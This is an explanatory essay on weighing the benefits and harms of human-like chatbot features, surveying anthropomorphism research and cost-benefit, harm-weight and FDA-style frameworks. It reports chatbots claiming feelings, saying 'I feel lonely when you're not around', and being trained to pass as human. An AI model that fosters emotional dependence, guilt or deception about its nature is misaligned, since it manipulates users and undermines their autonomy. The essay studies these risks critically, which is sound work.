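# Weighing the benefits of human-like features in AI chatbots against their harms

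## Human-like features in chatbots and the choice developers face

A human-like feature of an AI chatbot is a design choice, or a behaviour that came out of training, that encourages users to see the chatbot as a person. Examples include names, realistic voices, messages that describe feelings, and a stored record of earlier chats that lets the chatbot bring up a user's sick dog a week later. Researchers mostly call these "anthropomorphic features" or "cues". General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have some of them, while AI companions, which companies offer mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, depend on them. Some people also turn to assistants for company. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) recounts that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for a time and set about making its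 successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier".

*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual reasons developers give chatbots human-like features: conversation feels more natural, people who struggle with technology find the chatbot easier to use, and some users get comfort or motivation from it. The same features can lead people to trust a chatbot too much, depend on it and, in rare cases, suffer severe harm. Researchers disagree about how developers should decide which features are worth having.

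### Why people see a person in the machine

Anthropomorphism is a user's attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from anthropomorphic design, which refers to the names, faces and first-person phrases that a developer gives a chatbot. The distinction matters in practice because developers control these features but can only guess which human qualities users will attribute to the chatbot, and this will differ from one user to the next.

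The standard explanation of why people anthropomorphize comes from *On seeing human*, by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), which sets out three factors that make anthropomorphism more or less likely. Of the 22 ethical studies of human-like chatbots covered in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, by Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), seven relied on this theory, more than on any other, and twelve offered no theory.

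Elicited agent knowledge is what a person already knows about people, and how readily it comes to mind. Everyone knows a lot about people, starting with themselves, so they use this knowledge by default to reason about anything unfamiliar. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, which applies the theory to robots, a human shape, voice or gesture brings it to mind faster. Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and predict the things one deals with. If a machine behaves unpredictably, people can easily explain it with "it wants to" or "it thinks that". Sociality motivation is the desire for company, and people who lack company look for it elsewhere. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers made people more aware of their own loneliness, and those people rated vaguely humanoid robots as markedly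 more human-like.

A chatbot engages all three factors because it produces fluent human language, gives replies that are hard to predict, and answers at any hour. The sociality factor puts developers in an uncomfortable position because the users most inclined to see a person in the chatbot are likely to include those with the fewest people around them.

A famous experiment from 1994 seemed to show that knowing a computer is a machine does not stop people from treating it socially. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University had students take a short lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching. Some students rated the lesson on that computer, and others on an identical one in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the computer that had done the teaching and 4.5 on the other, as if students were being polite to it. The program had no face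 or voice and never used the word "I". Researchers took the result as evidence that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers automatically, whatever they know about them.

That experiment has not held up well. It had ten people in each condition, and when Heyselaar (2023) repeated it with 132 people in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, the average was 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar suspects that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, and points to an earlier study in which people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks rated it lower on intimacy and likability each time. Heyselaar also acknowledges that participants may have been polite in both rooms because people today may assume that all computers share data. Others still expect the effect with chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication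 with LLMs* argues that chatbots are new and give far richer social signals than a desktop computer. Akbulut and colleagues describe later work that fits both results, in which people behave more or less socially depending on the human-like cues a technology presents. If that is right, people will be much more polite to a talking companion than to a bare desktop computer, and the developer's choice of features matters a good deal.

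Language may be the strongest cue. Until recently, only people could hold a long and varied conversation, so listeners treat fluent talk as a sign of a mind. Freire and colleagues call the result "linguistic pareidolia", after the habit of seeing faces in clouds, and think it may occur even when people know they are talking to a program. Their paper is a conceptual review and does not measure the effect, but the pattern is old. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist with scripted replies, credited it with understanding it did not have.

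### The features and where they come from

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind list nineteen human-like features of chatbots, voice assistants and social robots. The table gives the main ones for chatbots. Its last column shows where each feature comes from, based on their account and on the newer systems described below the table.

| Feature | Example | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | "I'm available to help you anytime" | Training on human text |
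| Claimed feelings | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" | Training on human text |
| Claimed personal history | "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger" | Training on human text |
| Memory of the user | "I remember you telling me you were a fan of this band" | Deliberate choice |
| Statement of a relationship | "You're my best friend" | Either |
| Statement of dependence | "I feel lonely when you're not around" | Either |
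| Voice | Realistic speech in Siri and Google Assistant | Deliberate choice |
| Face or body | Customisable avatars in Replika, an AI companion | Deliberate choice |
| Name | Alexa | Deliberate choice |

Developers choose a chatbot's name, voice and avatar, along with smaller touches such as emojis or the "typing" icon familiar from messaging apps. A chatbot's claims to have feelings or a childhood usually come from its training. A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and people write about their moods and memories. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis of common sources of training dialogue, in which a fifth of the dialogues contained remarks that would be anthropomorphic coming from a machine, such as claiming to have cried at a film. Later training for helpfulness can add more such remarks without anyone intending it.

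Human-like features can come from a developer's instructions or appear without them, and one research chatbot had both kinds. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a chatbot called Day, built on a model from Anthropic. The researchers instructed Day to keep a consistent character, refer back to earlier conversations, write like a friend, show curiosity about the user's life and present itself as human. They gave no instructions about natural turn-taking, fitting emotional responses or mirroring the user's language, but Day showed all three.

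Developers can control human-like features even when those features originate in training data. They train most general-purpose assistants to deny having feelings. When Karami and colleagues asked ChatGPT's models directly about inner states, they often got disclaimers, so they added indirect questions and role-play to draw out human-like behaviour. They still catalogued seventeen kinds, and some of their examples come from the disclaimers themselves ("As an AI language model, I can understand that"). Training can also make chatbots more human-like. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to pass for a person in private messaging, with an invented biography, a long-term memory and a chosen delay before each message. They scored a conversation zero if the chatbot revealed that it was an AI. Their best model met their strict standard in 39% of test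 cases, compared with 32% for the best model without the special training.

The most systematic measurement of these behaviours comes from Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They had a simulated user hold 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) and checked every reply for fourteen behaviours. The four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building behaviours, such as expressing empathy and validation, were the most frequent, followed by first-person pronouns. Conversations about friendship had the most human-like behaviour overall. For most of the behaviours, more than half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a developer who tests only single replies will miss many of them. The models are old now,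 but the reason for testing whole conversations still applies. Ibrahim and colleagues also had 1,101 people talk to either a strongly or a minimally human-like chatbot, and the participants' impressions matched what the automated test predicted.

### Two routes to harm

Seeing a chatbot as human-like is unlikely to hurt anyone by itself. Akbulut and colleagues argue that harm comes through two further steps, trust and emotional attachment.

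They accept trust that matches what a system can do, but worry about trust that rests on feeling close to it. Repeated friendly exchanges create a sense of closeness, the user starts to share things normally kept for a partner or close friend, and sympathetic replies draw out more. What people believe about their conversation partner also affects how much they share. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants revealed more personal information when the researchers had led them to think the chatbot was a person.

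Attachment begins when a user starts treating the chatbot as a partner in a relationship rather than a tool. The bond is one-sided, and it gives the company behind the chatbot influence over the user's feelings and decisions. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that text from a language model created more closeness than text from real people, but only when it was labelled as human. This suggests that telling users they are talking to an AI reduces the closeness they feel. However, the experiment covered first encounters, and Replika users have formed lasting attachments to their chatbots even though Replika is sold openly as an AI.

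Trust leads most directly to oversharing and overreliance. Someone who confides in a chatbot is also giving data to a company, often with no way to take it back, and a leak could expose that person to harassment or blackmail. Someone who relies on it for medical, legal or emotional advice may get good answers most of the time but a bad one in a crisis, with nobody else to ask. Users who become attached to a chatbot as a friend or lover can feel betrayed when it produces something cold or nonsensical. Some feel so responsible for its welfare that they feel guilty for neglecting it and keep checking on it, to the detriment of their own lives. A line like "I feel lonely when you're not around" is likely to produce that guilt. This reliance becomes emotional dependence when it persists despite harming the user or is distressing to break.

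A user who trusts or loves a chatbot may adopt its stated opinions or leave decisions to it, and a company or a criminal can exploit that to manipulate the user. Akbulut and colleagues add that the user loses some autonomy even if nobody meant to steer them.

Ferrario and colleagues instead distinguish users who take a chatbot for an expert, users who believe it cares about them, and users who give it a social role such as friend or partner. This refinement is useful because someone can defer to a supposed expert without feeling any fondness for it, and removing the chatbot's affectionate phrases would do little for that person. But only six of the 22 studies in their review were empirical. The ways that human-like features could lead to harm are plausible, and some have evidence behind them, but a list of possible harms doesn't show how often any of them happens.

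### The question developers face

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, an earlier Google DeepMind report, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) set out the general standard that relationships with AI assistants should benefit users, preserve their autonomy and not rest on "unwarranted emotional entanglement". Akbulut and colleagues turned this concern into a test for individual features. They wrote that before building in a feature, a developer needs to assess whether its benefits justify the likelihood and severity of harm to the users exposed to it. Likelihood here means the share of those users who are harmed, and severity means how badly each of them is harmed.

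People disagree about what counts as a benefit. Akbulut and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted by features that keep users "engaged with and emotionally reliant on" their products. Engagement is how often, how long and how willingly people use a product. It can rise while users' lives get no better, so it is not the same as user benefit, such as less loneliness or better learning.

They doubted that any single standard method could compare benefits and harms for every product, because harms depend on context, change over repeated use and involve subjective judgement. They also asked, without answering, whether harms should count for more than benefits, and whether some features should be ruled out because the harm they could cause is especially severe. A developer could make harms count for more by applying a harm weight, a number above 1 that multiplies the harms before the comparison.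 An exclusion rule would rule out a feature whatever its benefits.

The choice of method can change the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an affectionate voice gives a million people a little comfort each but causes a grave crisis for three of them. A developer who simply compares the benefits with the harms might keep the voice. Adding a harm weight might reverse that decision, depending on the size of the weight and how the developer compares a crisis with a little comfort. An exclusion rule that covers such crises would ban the voice, even though a million people would lose that comfort.

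People hold four positions on these questions. The first is that developers should weigh the benefits and harms of each feature in the setting where people will use it, since the same voice or memory may help in one product and hurt in another. The second is that developers should make this comparison but count harms more heavily than benefits. The third is that they should rule out any feature that could cause severe harm, however much it helps everyone else. The fourth is that they should keep human-like features, protect users with safeguards and let adults choose for themselves. A company can combine these positions, for instance by banning claims of dependence outright and weighing everything else case by case.

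## Weighing each feature in its context

The first position is that no human-like feature is good or bad in general, so developers should judge each one in the product that will include it. Its best-known defenders, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, hold that the kind and degree of human-likeness a chatbot may have should be decided case by case. The only rule they describe as close to agreed for every product is disclosure, or telling users that they are talking to an AI.

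### Why context matters

Akbulut and colleagues' main argument starts with harm that arises indirectly, through trust and attachment. They point out that some features make a chatbot seem human much more readily than others, and that many of these impressions are harmless. A busy accountant and a recently widowed man may react quite differently to the same voice, and judging the voice in general would average over their reactions.

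Human-likeness can have opposite effects in different settings. Warmth tends to make people tell a chatbot more. But Akbulut and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like robots in healthcare may make people feel ashamed and therefore reluctant to share important information. A developer might therefore make a companion less warm so that people don't reveal too much, or make a medical robot less human-like so that patients reveal enough.

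Ferrario and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Stefanie Klein of experiments on human-like cues in text chatbots. It found that the cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, such as trust and rapport, and that the effect varied with the type of cue, the task and how structured the conversation was. This supports judging features in context, but it is little evidence of whether they benefit users, because some of the harms also begin with trust and rapport.

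In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue against treating all users alike, because the same empathic sentence may console one person, trap another in dependence and strengthen a third person's delusion. If a developer removed empathic language from every reply, isolated people who benefit from it would lose it too. Xu and colleagues cite research on students with nobody else to talk to, in which companion chatbots eased some students' suicidal thoughts. They add that a cold reply can hurt someone whose distress comes partly from not being believed. They also expect people who cannot get warmth from a mainstream chatbot to look for it in freely downloadable models or role-play communities, where harm is harder to see. A developer would need some idea of how many people would move before giving this prediction much weight.

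Peter, Riemer and West, in a 2025 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, asked whether developers should "lean into" chatbots' human-like abilities or "dehumanize" the systems, and concluded that it depends on the use. In a shorter account of the same work, *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans* (Peter, West and Riemer, 2025), they describe tutors that play Socrates and adapt their questions to each student, and chatbots that explain legal or health information at the reader's level. They also warn that a trusted companion could casually recommend a product mid-chat. They want each system to be tested for how human-like it is and given a published rating, and they want legislators to set acceptable levels of risk for particular contexts and age groups. The reasoning is the same as in judging every feature separately, but this approach is coarser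 because one limit might cover all tutoring products for children.

The wider literature supports this position less strongly than it first appears to. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethical studies, found no overall verdict for or against human-like design, and concluded that its acceptability depends on the use. But they cite only six of the 22 studies for that conclusion. One of the six is a report by Gabriel and colleagues that shares authors with the paper by Akbulut and colleagues, so the two are hardly independent. Two others recommend that designers judge what is "appropriate" but don't specify what would count.

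Ferrario and colleagues see a rough hierarchy in the studies they review. Simple features that just make a chatbot easier to use are more tolerable than simulated empathy or a role such as therapist, friend or partner. Roles are harder to accept because people expect things of a friend, such as loyalty, that a chatbot cannot give. What users understand also matters. Some of the researchers accept an illusion that users enter knowingly, for example for entertainment, but object when a company blurs the line between fiction and reality to keep people hooked.

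Reviews of particular uses reach similar conclusions. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026) reports that the benefits of companion chatbots depend on how well they fit the user and on how people use them. According to *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025), human-like features may help people feel connected, but researchers want the decision to use them to depend on context. One worry specific to mental health care is that calling a chatbot a "therapist" promises patients a kind of treatment it cannot provide.

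### The test of an appropriate relationship

To judge a feature in context, developers need some idea of what a good result looks like. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues offer one for AI assistants in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024). They asked what makes relationships between people morally acceptable and applied the answers to relationships between people and AI. They deliberately chose a minimal standard, defining a relationship as "appropriate" as long as it is not inappropriate. Beyond that, people are free to want whatever they like from a chatbot.

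The first of the four values in their test is benefit. A relationship does not always have to be good for someone, but if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, there is a presumption against it. Flourishing is about the longer term, especially whether people have room to grow into who they want to be. A chatbot that always agrees with its user may be pleasant every day but give them fewer chances to notice a mistake.

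Autonomy means acting on motives that are one's own. Manzini and colleagues borrow three conditions for valid consent from medical ethics: the person must be capable of deciding, must decide voluntarily, and must know the relevant facts. An emotionally dependent user may not be staying voluntarily, because leaving has become too painful to be a real option. Accepting the terms of service on the first day does not solve this, since nobody can foresee at that point how the relationship will develop.

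Care is a commitment to meeting another's needs. Manzini and colleagues assume that the chatbot feels nothing and so cannot care about anyone, which leaves the duty of care with the developer. They imagine a visually impaired person who decides not to join an assistance programme because an AI assistant already helps them get around the city. If the company then discontinues the assistant, it owes that user some protection from the consequences.

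How much each value matters depends on the relationship. People expect confidentiality from a therapist but not from a shopkeeper. A teacher's authority over a pupil calls for safeguards that two adult friends don't need. Similarly, an AI tutor for children may need protections that would be pointless in an assistant for adult artists.

Only the first of the four values is a simple comparison of gains and losses. A feature could make most users happier and still fail on autonomy because it works by making them too attached to leave. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers never intentionally design assistants to create emotional dependence, for example by making users believe the chatbot missed them while they were away. So even defenders of case-by-case judgement come close to ruling out some designs entirely, although their rule depends on what the developer intended.

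The test has limits, some of which Manzini and colleagues acknowledge. They drew the values from Western philosophy, and other cultures may judge relationships differently. Some people choose a chatbot because it isn't a person and has no needs or moods of its own, and it's unclear why the standards of human friendship should apply to what they want from it.

### The steps of the analysis

Neither Akbulut and colleagues nor Manzini and colleagues set out a complete procedure, but a developer could assemble one from their recommendations.

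The developer first defines the feature narrowly enough that an engineer could switch it off. "Warmth" is too vague to evaluate, but "the chatbot tells returning users that it missed them" is specific enough. The developer also needs a less human-like alternative for comparison, which should be the closest version of the product that does the same job without the feature. Without that comparison, the developer will attribute everything people like about the product to the feature.

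The next step is to list who stands to gain and who is at risk. Akbulut and colleagues suggest looking for groups who may be especially susceptible, such as children, older people and people without enough company. The list should also include people who never use the product. Manzini and colleagues describe someone who enjoys a relationship with an assistant but neglects family members who depend on them. Akbulut and colleagues do not specify whose benefits count, but engagement should not count as a benefit, because a feature would then score well for making people unable to stop using the product.

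For each group, the developer then estimates how many people will gain or lose and by how much. Published studies, interviews and experiments can all help, though users may not notice their own overreliance, so Akbulut and colleagues recommend also watching what people do. The estimates go into a simple formula:

net benefit = sum of (people who gain × gain per person) − sum of (people who lose × loss per person)

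The developer lists each group separately, so a mild harm to many people and a severe harm to a few both count. The developer then does the same calculation for the alternative and picks the version with the higher net benefit, or neither if both are negative.

These estimates are still guesses, so the next step is to test them, first in a sandbox, a closed environment where the product cannot affect the public, and then in a pilot with a limited number of users. Akbulut and colleagues think sandbox tests are especially useful for finding unintended human-like behaviour. A developer need not drop a feature because of a bad result. If a friendly manner leads people to share too much, the developer can add privacy protections. If it might lead to dependence, the developer can set up a way to refer people in trouble to human professionals. Either change alters the estimates, so the developer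 has to weigh the benefits and harms again.

Manzini and colleagues also want developers to measure how often the assistant produces toxic replies and how willingly users follow its advice. They say toxic replies should be reduced to a "minimum" before release, but acknowledge that this word could mean either the lowest level engineers can achieve or the lowest level it is morally acceptable to risk.

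After release, the developer keeps monitoring, with users' consent, and revises the estimates as evidence comes in. Akbulut and colleagues say the developer may have to halt the release or change the chatbot if serious problems appear only at this stage. They recommend explaining the change to users and involving them in it, because a sudden loss of warmth can distress people who are already attached to the chatbot.

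### An invented example

Suppose an app has 1,000,000 adult users, and its developer is considering letting the chatbot tell people that it missed them. All figures here are invented. The developer counts a little extra comfort as one unit and measures every gain and loss against an app with no greeting.

The developer estimates that 200,000 people would enjoy the message and gain 1 unit each. Another 20,000 would lose 5 units each, perhaps because they feel guilty about leaving the chatbot alone and keep checking on it. Ten people would become so dependent that they suffer a grave crisis, which the developer counts as a loss of 5,000 units each. The gains total 200,000 units and the losses 150,000, so the net benefit is 50,000 units. If 50 people suffered a crisis instead of ten, there would be a net loss of 150,000 units.

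The less human-like alternative is a warm greeting that doesn't claim the chatbot missed the user, such as "Welcome back, how did the interview go?" The developer expects this greeting to provide slightly less comfort (180,000 units), but expects far fewer people to feel guilty and only two to suffer a crisis.

| Version | Gains | Moderate losses | Severe losses | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
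| "I missed you", 10 crises | 200,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 | +50,000 |
| "I missed you", 50 crises | 200,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | −150,000 |
| Warm greeting, 2 crises | 180,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | +150,000 |

The warm greeting has the highest total. A developer who had compared "I missed you" only with no greeting might have kept it, because +50,000 looks good. But compared with the warm greeting, "I missed you" adds 20,000 units of comfort and 120,000 units of harm. Multiplying the harms by a harm weight would lower all three totals, and a cut-off for severe harm could rule out a version before anyone added up its benefits.

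The result applies only to this app. In a language course where "I missed you" is a line in a role-play, perhaps very few learners would take the line seriously, and the developer would have to estimate the benefits and harms again.

### Problems with the sum

The units are open to dispute. Nobody has measured how many small comforts offset one crisis, and some people would deny that any number could. If the developer in the example counted a crisis as 10,000 units instead of 5,000, the net benefit of "I missed you" would fall from +50,000 to zero. Akbulut and colleagues concede that the conditions of the analysis are "subjective and uncertain".

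Defenders can reply that developers make this trade-off whenever they release a feature, and that writing down the numbers at least lets other people challenge them. The developer can also check whether the disputed number changes the decision. In the example it doesn't, because the plain greeting is the better choice whatever value the developer gives a crisis. But suppose the plain greeting gave people only 60,000 units of comfort. Then "I missed you" would be the better choice only if a crisis counted for less than 7,500 units. The reply therefore works much better when a good alternative exists than when the human-like feature provides most of the comfort.

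A second problem is that the benefits and harms fall on different people. Someone who agrees to risky surgery accepts the danger for the sake of their own health. In the app, ten people suffer a crisis while 200,000 others get a little comfort, and the net benefit doesn't help those ten.

Defenders can partly answer this with the relationship test, because Manzini and colleagues apply it to each relationship, not to the total across all users. For the 20,000 people who feel guilty, the burdens outweigh the benefits, so there is a presumption against their relationships with the chatbot even if the app does more good than harm overall. A developer who accepts the test would have to find those users and change how the chatbot treats them.

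Vulnerable users are difficult to identify. Xu and colleagues argue against relying on lists of vulnerable groups, partly because the groups overlap. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, and ask which group's rules should apply. Vulnerability also changes over time, for example after a divorce or a lost job. The researchers want the chatbot to respond to signs in the conversation, such as distress when the chatbot is unavailable, and to stop treating the user as vulnerable when the signs pass. They make an exception for children, because the chatbot may be shaping what a child expects of relationships even if the conversation shows no sign of it.

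Xu and colleagues also argue that harm usually builds up over a relationship, through many small affirmations that each look harmless. An affectionate reply and a neutral, practical one can do the same damage if both are available without limit. This is a reason to doubt that features are the right thing to judge. A developer might approve a memory, a voice and an affectionate greeting one at a time and never examine what they do together over six months. The procedure can account for this if the developer tests the combination as one feature over long use, but those tests take longer and make it harder to tell which part caused the harm.

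The context can also be unclear. Manzini and colleagues describe a young person who uses an AI tutor to learn coding and starts confiding in it for emotional support. The developer may have weighed the tutor's friendly manner only for coding lessons, where it did little harm, and not for emotional support. The researchers accept that this makes it hard to find safeguards for a general-purpose assistant that work in every case.

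The most serious problem is that the rarest harm can decide the result. In the example, "I missed you" does more good than harm only if fewer than 20 people in a million suffer a crisis. A pilot is unlikely to show whether the rate is above or below that threshold. With 10,000 users, it would record no crises about 90% of the time if the true rate were 10 in a million, and about 61% of the time if it were 50 in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 20 in a million, the developer would need a pilot of about 150,000 people with no crises. If the true rate were 50 in a million, a pilot that size would have seven or eight crises on average. Some users would also have a crisis for unrelated reasons, which would make the results harder to interpret.

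Monitoring after release can reveal rare harms because many more people are using the chatbot, but even good monitoring would detect a rare crisis only after some people had suffered it. Ferrario and colleagues also found that proposals for sandboxes and monitoring are still mostly plans, and that researchers have not settled which measurements should trigger a redesign. The procedure works much better for more common harms. In the example, a pilot of 10,000 people would include about 200 who felt guilty about leaving the chatbot, enough for a developer to notice the problem and try the plain greeting instead.

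## Counting harms more heavily than benefits

The second position weighs benefits against harms but counts harms more heavily, so a developer may release a feature only if it does clearly more good than harm. The developer can apply a harm weight, such as multiplying every harm by 2, so that the benefits must be at least twice as large as the harms. Alternatively, the developer can apply a burden of proof and hold the feature back until good evidence shows that it helps more than it hurts. The arguments for this position come mostly from moral philosophy and the regulation of medicines, and some of them support one method better than the other.

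### The duty not to harm

Most people think it is worse to hurt someone than to fail to help someone by the same amount. The philosopher W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, described several "prima facie duties", meaning duties that hold unless a more pressing one overrides them. These include beneficence, the duty to make other people's lives better, and non-maleficence, the duty not to injure them. Ross thought non-maleficence was "more stringent", and pointed out that people would not generally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive, even though the gain and the loss would be equal if they were simply added up.

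A weightier duty can still override any of these duties. Ross would break a trivial promise to prevent a serious accident, and non-maleficence is on the same list as keeping promises. His view therefore supports counting harms more heavily than benefits, but not forbidding harms whatever the benefit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two later defences. Warren Quinn argues that people have a stronger right not to be harmed than to be helped, so harming them is much harder to justify than not helping them. Frances Kamm imagines a runaway trolley heading for five people, and a bystander who could divert it onto a track with five others. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, the bystander could toss a coin to decide, but Kamm thinks the bystander clearly must not divert the trolley.

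James Rachels disagrees, arguing that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He describes one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another who plans to do so but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels sees no moral difference between the two. Quinn replies that the distinction between killing and letting die concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad. This reply fits the situation of a developer deciding on a release, who is asking what would justify it.

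It is less obvious that a developer "does" harm to a user who becomes dependent. Uncertainty about who will suffer does not excuse the developer, because a poisoner kills the victim even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing. The fact that users would have found another affectionate app is not much of an excuse either. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder describes a torturer whose colleague would have done the same job, and thinks this makes the torturer no less guilty. But a crisis usually has several causes, and the comparison with poisoning becomes weaker the more the rest of the user's life contributed to the crisis.

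Biomedical ethics has long dealt with these duties, and *Ethical Implications of Mental Health Chatbots* (Leis, 2025) builds its framework on that field. Ferrario and colleagues describe the framework as combining respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice with values from AI ethics such as transparency and human oversight. But "no single principle always takes priority" among the four medical principles, according to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021). Tom Beauchamp, who developed the principles with James Childress, rejects a rule that would always put not harming first because, as he explains in *beneficência*, the harm may be trivial and the benefit substantial.

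This is a good objection to ranking harms strictly above benefits, but it doesn't rule out giving harms more weight. A vaccine that causes sore arms but protects people from a deadly disease is still worth having if the sore arms count two or even ten times as much.

### Risk without gain or consent

Ross also complained that adding up good and bad ignores the "highly personal character of duty", because it treats who receives the good as irrelevant. In the invented app from the previous section, the message "I missed you" comforts some users and harms others. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter on medical ethics, points out that harming one person to help another is harder to justify than causing a patient a small harm to spare that same patient a larger one. Ferrario and colleagues note that human-like design can also serve a company's targets for engagement and retention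 while users and institutions bear the harm.

Consent can make it acceptable to expose someone to harm, but chatbot users have rarely given meaningful consent. Akbulut and colleagues describe the tendency to see human qualities in a machine as largely involuntary, so a person can agree to use an app without agreeing to become attached to it, and may not notice the attachment forming. The chatbot's words may also mislead them. Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie, and a company whose chatbot tells users it missed them arguably breaks that promise.

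The argument from consent weakens as users learn more. Someone who has used the plain version for a year, read about the risks and still wants the affectionate one has accepted much more of the risk than a new user. A developer who relies on this argument should be willing to use a lower weight for harms to that person.

### Lasting harm and late evidence

When evidence is limited, developers have a reason to hold back human-like features, because they can add a feature such as a greeting later, but nobody can undo a suicide. The precautionary principle applies the same reasoning to public policy. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Stronger versions of the principle require whoever proposes an activity to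 show that it is safe.

The principle needs limits because almost everything carries some risk. Even opening a storm door, an example from *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, could hit a toddler who has wandered up to it. The principle, as the chapter states it, therefore forbids only "excessive" risk, which depends on how likely and how bad the harm is and whether the circumstances justify taking the chance. Precaution can also be a reason against delay. If companion chatbots ease some isolated students' suicidal thoughts, as research cited by Xu and colleagues suggests, delaying them could lead to deaths too.

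Evidence of engagement also appears long before evidence of harm. If a developer tested two greetings for two weeks, each on 10,000 people, the test would probably detect a rise from 40% to 42% in the share of users who return each day. But it would probably miss crises as rare as those in the invented app, and dependence may take months to develop, so early results will usually make the feature look better than it is.

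A harm weight can correct for this, but the correction should shrink as evidence improves. A weight based on the duty not to harm, or on the lack of consent, would remain even if the developer knew the exact number of crises. Developers who use a weight should therefore explain what it is for, so that people can tell when to change it.

### The invented example with a harm weight

With a harm weight *w*, the calculation becomes:

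weighted net benefit = benefits − *w* × harms

For "I missed you", that is 200,000 − *w* × 150,000. For the milder greeting, which doesn't claim that the chatbot missed the user, it is 180,000 − *w* × 30,000.

| Harm weight | "I missed you" | Milder greeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra weight) | +50,000 | +150,000 |
| 1.33 | about 0 | about +140,000 |
| 2 | −100,000 | +120,000 |
| 6 | −700,000 | 0 |

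The weight does not change this decision because the milder greeting was already the better choice. It matters more when the alternative is less beneficial. If the milder greeting gave only 60,000 units of comfort, the developer would choose "I missed you" without a weight, the milder greeting at a weight between about 1.17 and 2, and neither greeting at a weight above 2.

Applying a single weight to all harms also affects mild harms more than its defenders may expect. Doubling the harms of "I missed you" adds 150,000 units, 100,000 from guilt and 50,000 from crises. A developer worried mainly about irreversible harm could apply the weight to the crises alone, and "I missed you" would then break even at a weight of 2 instead of 1.33.

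### The burden of proof in medicine

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that all drugs can have side effects, so showing that one is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. A chatbot developer can usually release a feature without showing this and learn about its effects afterward.

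The FDA calls its assessment a "qualitative, subjective judgment" and does not multiply harms by a fixed number. It accepts more risk and uncertainty for a serious disease with no good treatment, and less when safer treatments exist or when the people taking the drug may be healthy. By the same reasoning, an affectionate greeting in a general-purpose app should be held to a strict standard, because most users are not ill and a plain greeting might work nearly as well. A chatbot for severely depressed people who cannot get a therapist could justify more risk if it worked.

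The FDA may also refuse a drug that some patients want if the risk is serious, most people would gain little, and nobody can tell in advance who would gain more. "I missed you" fits that description fairly well. A risky drug can still be approved if a lower dose keeps a meaningful benefit, much as the milder greeting keeps most of the comfort. It can also be approved if patients can tell early whether it helps, so that those who aren't helped can stop. Judging early would work less well for a companion chatbot, since a user may enjoy every conversation while becoming dependent.

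A chatbot that treats an illness would be a medical device, for which the FDA has separate guidance, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019). In November 2025, the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but no generative AI device for mental health, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The meeting did not cover general-purpose chatbots.

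The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) covers the committee's discussion of a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. Members thought it could bring therapy to more people, and sooner. They wanted trials that compared it with something better than a waiting list and measured patients' daily functioning as well as their symptoms. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot would miss signs of danger. The committee noted that the link between engagement and clinical outcomes may not be well understood, and it listed "unhealthy parasocial relationships", or one-sided bonds, among the risks of anthropomorphizing the chatbot.

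The committee asked for stronger evidence as supervision decreased. Members would consider sale without a prescription to people with a diagnosis only for mild depression, and they wanted proof that the chatbot worked as well as it did under supervision. They saw much more risk in a chatbot that diagnosed people by itself, and they set a far higher standard for children. One member, Tom Maddox, doubted that reminding users they were talking to a machine would be enough, and suggested that regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

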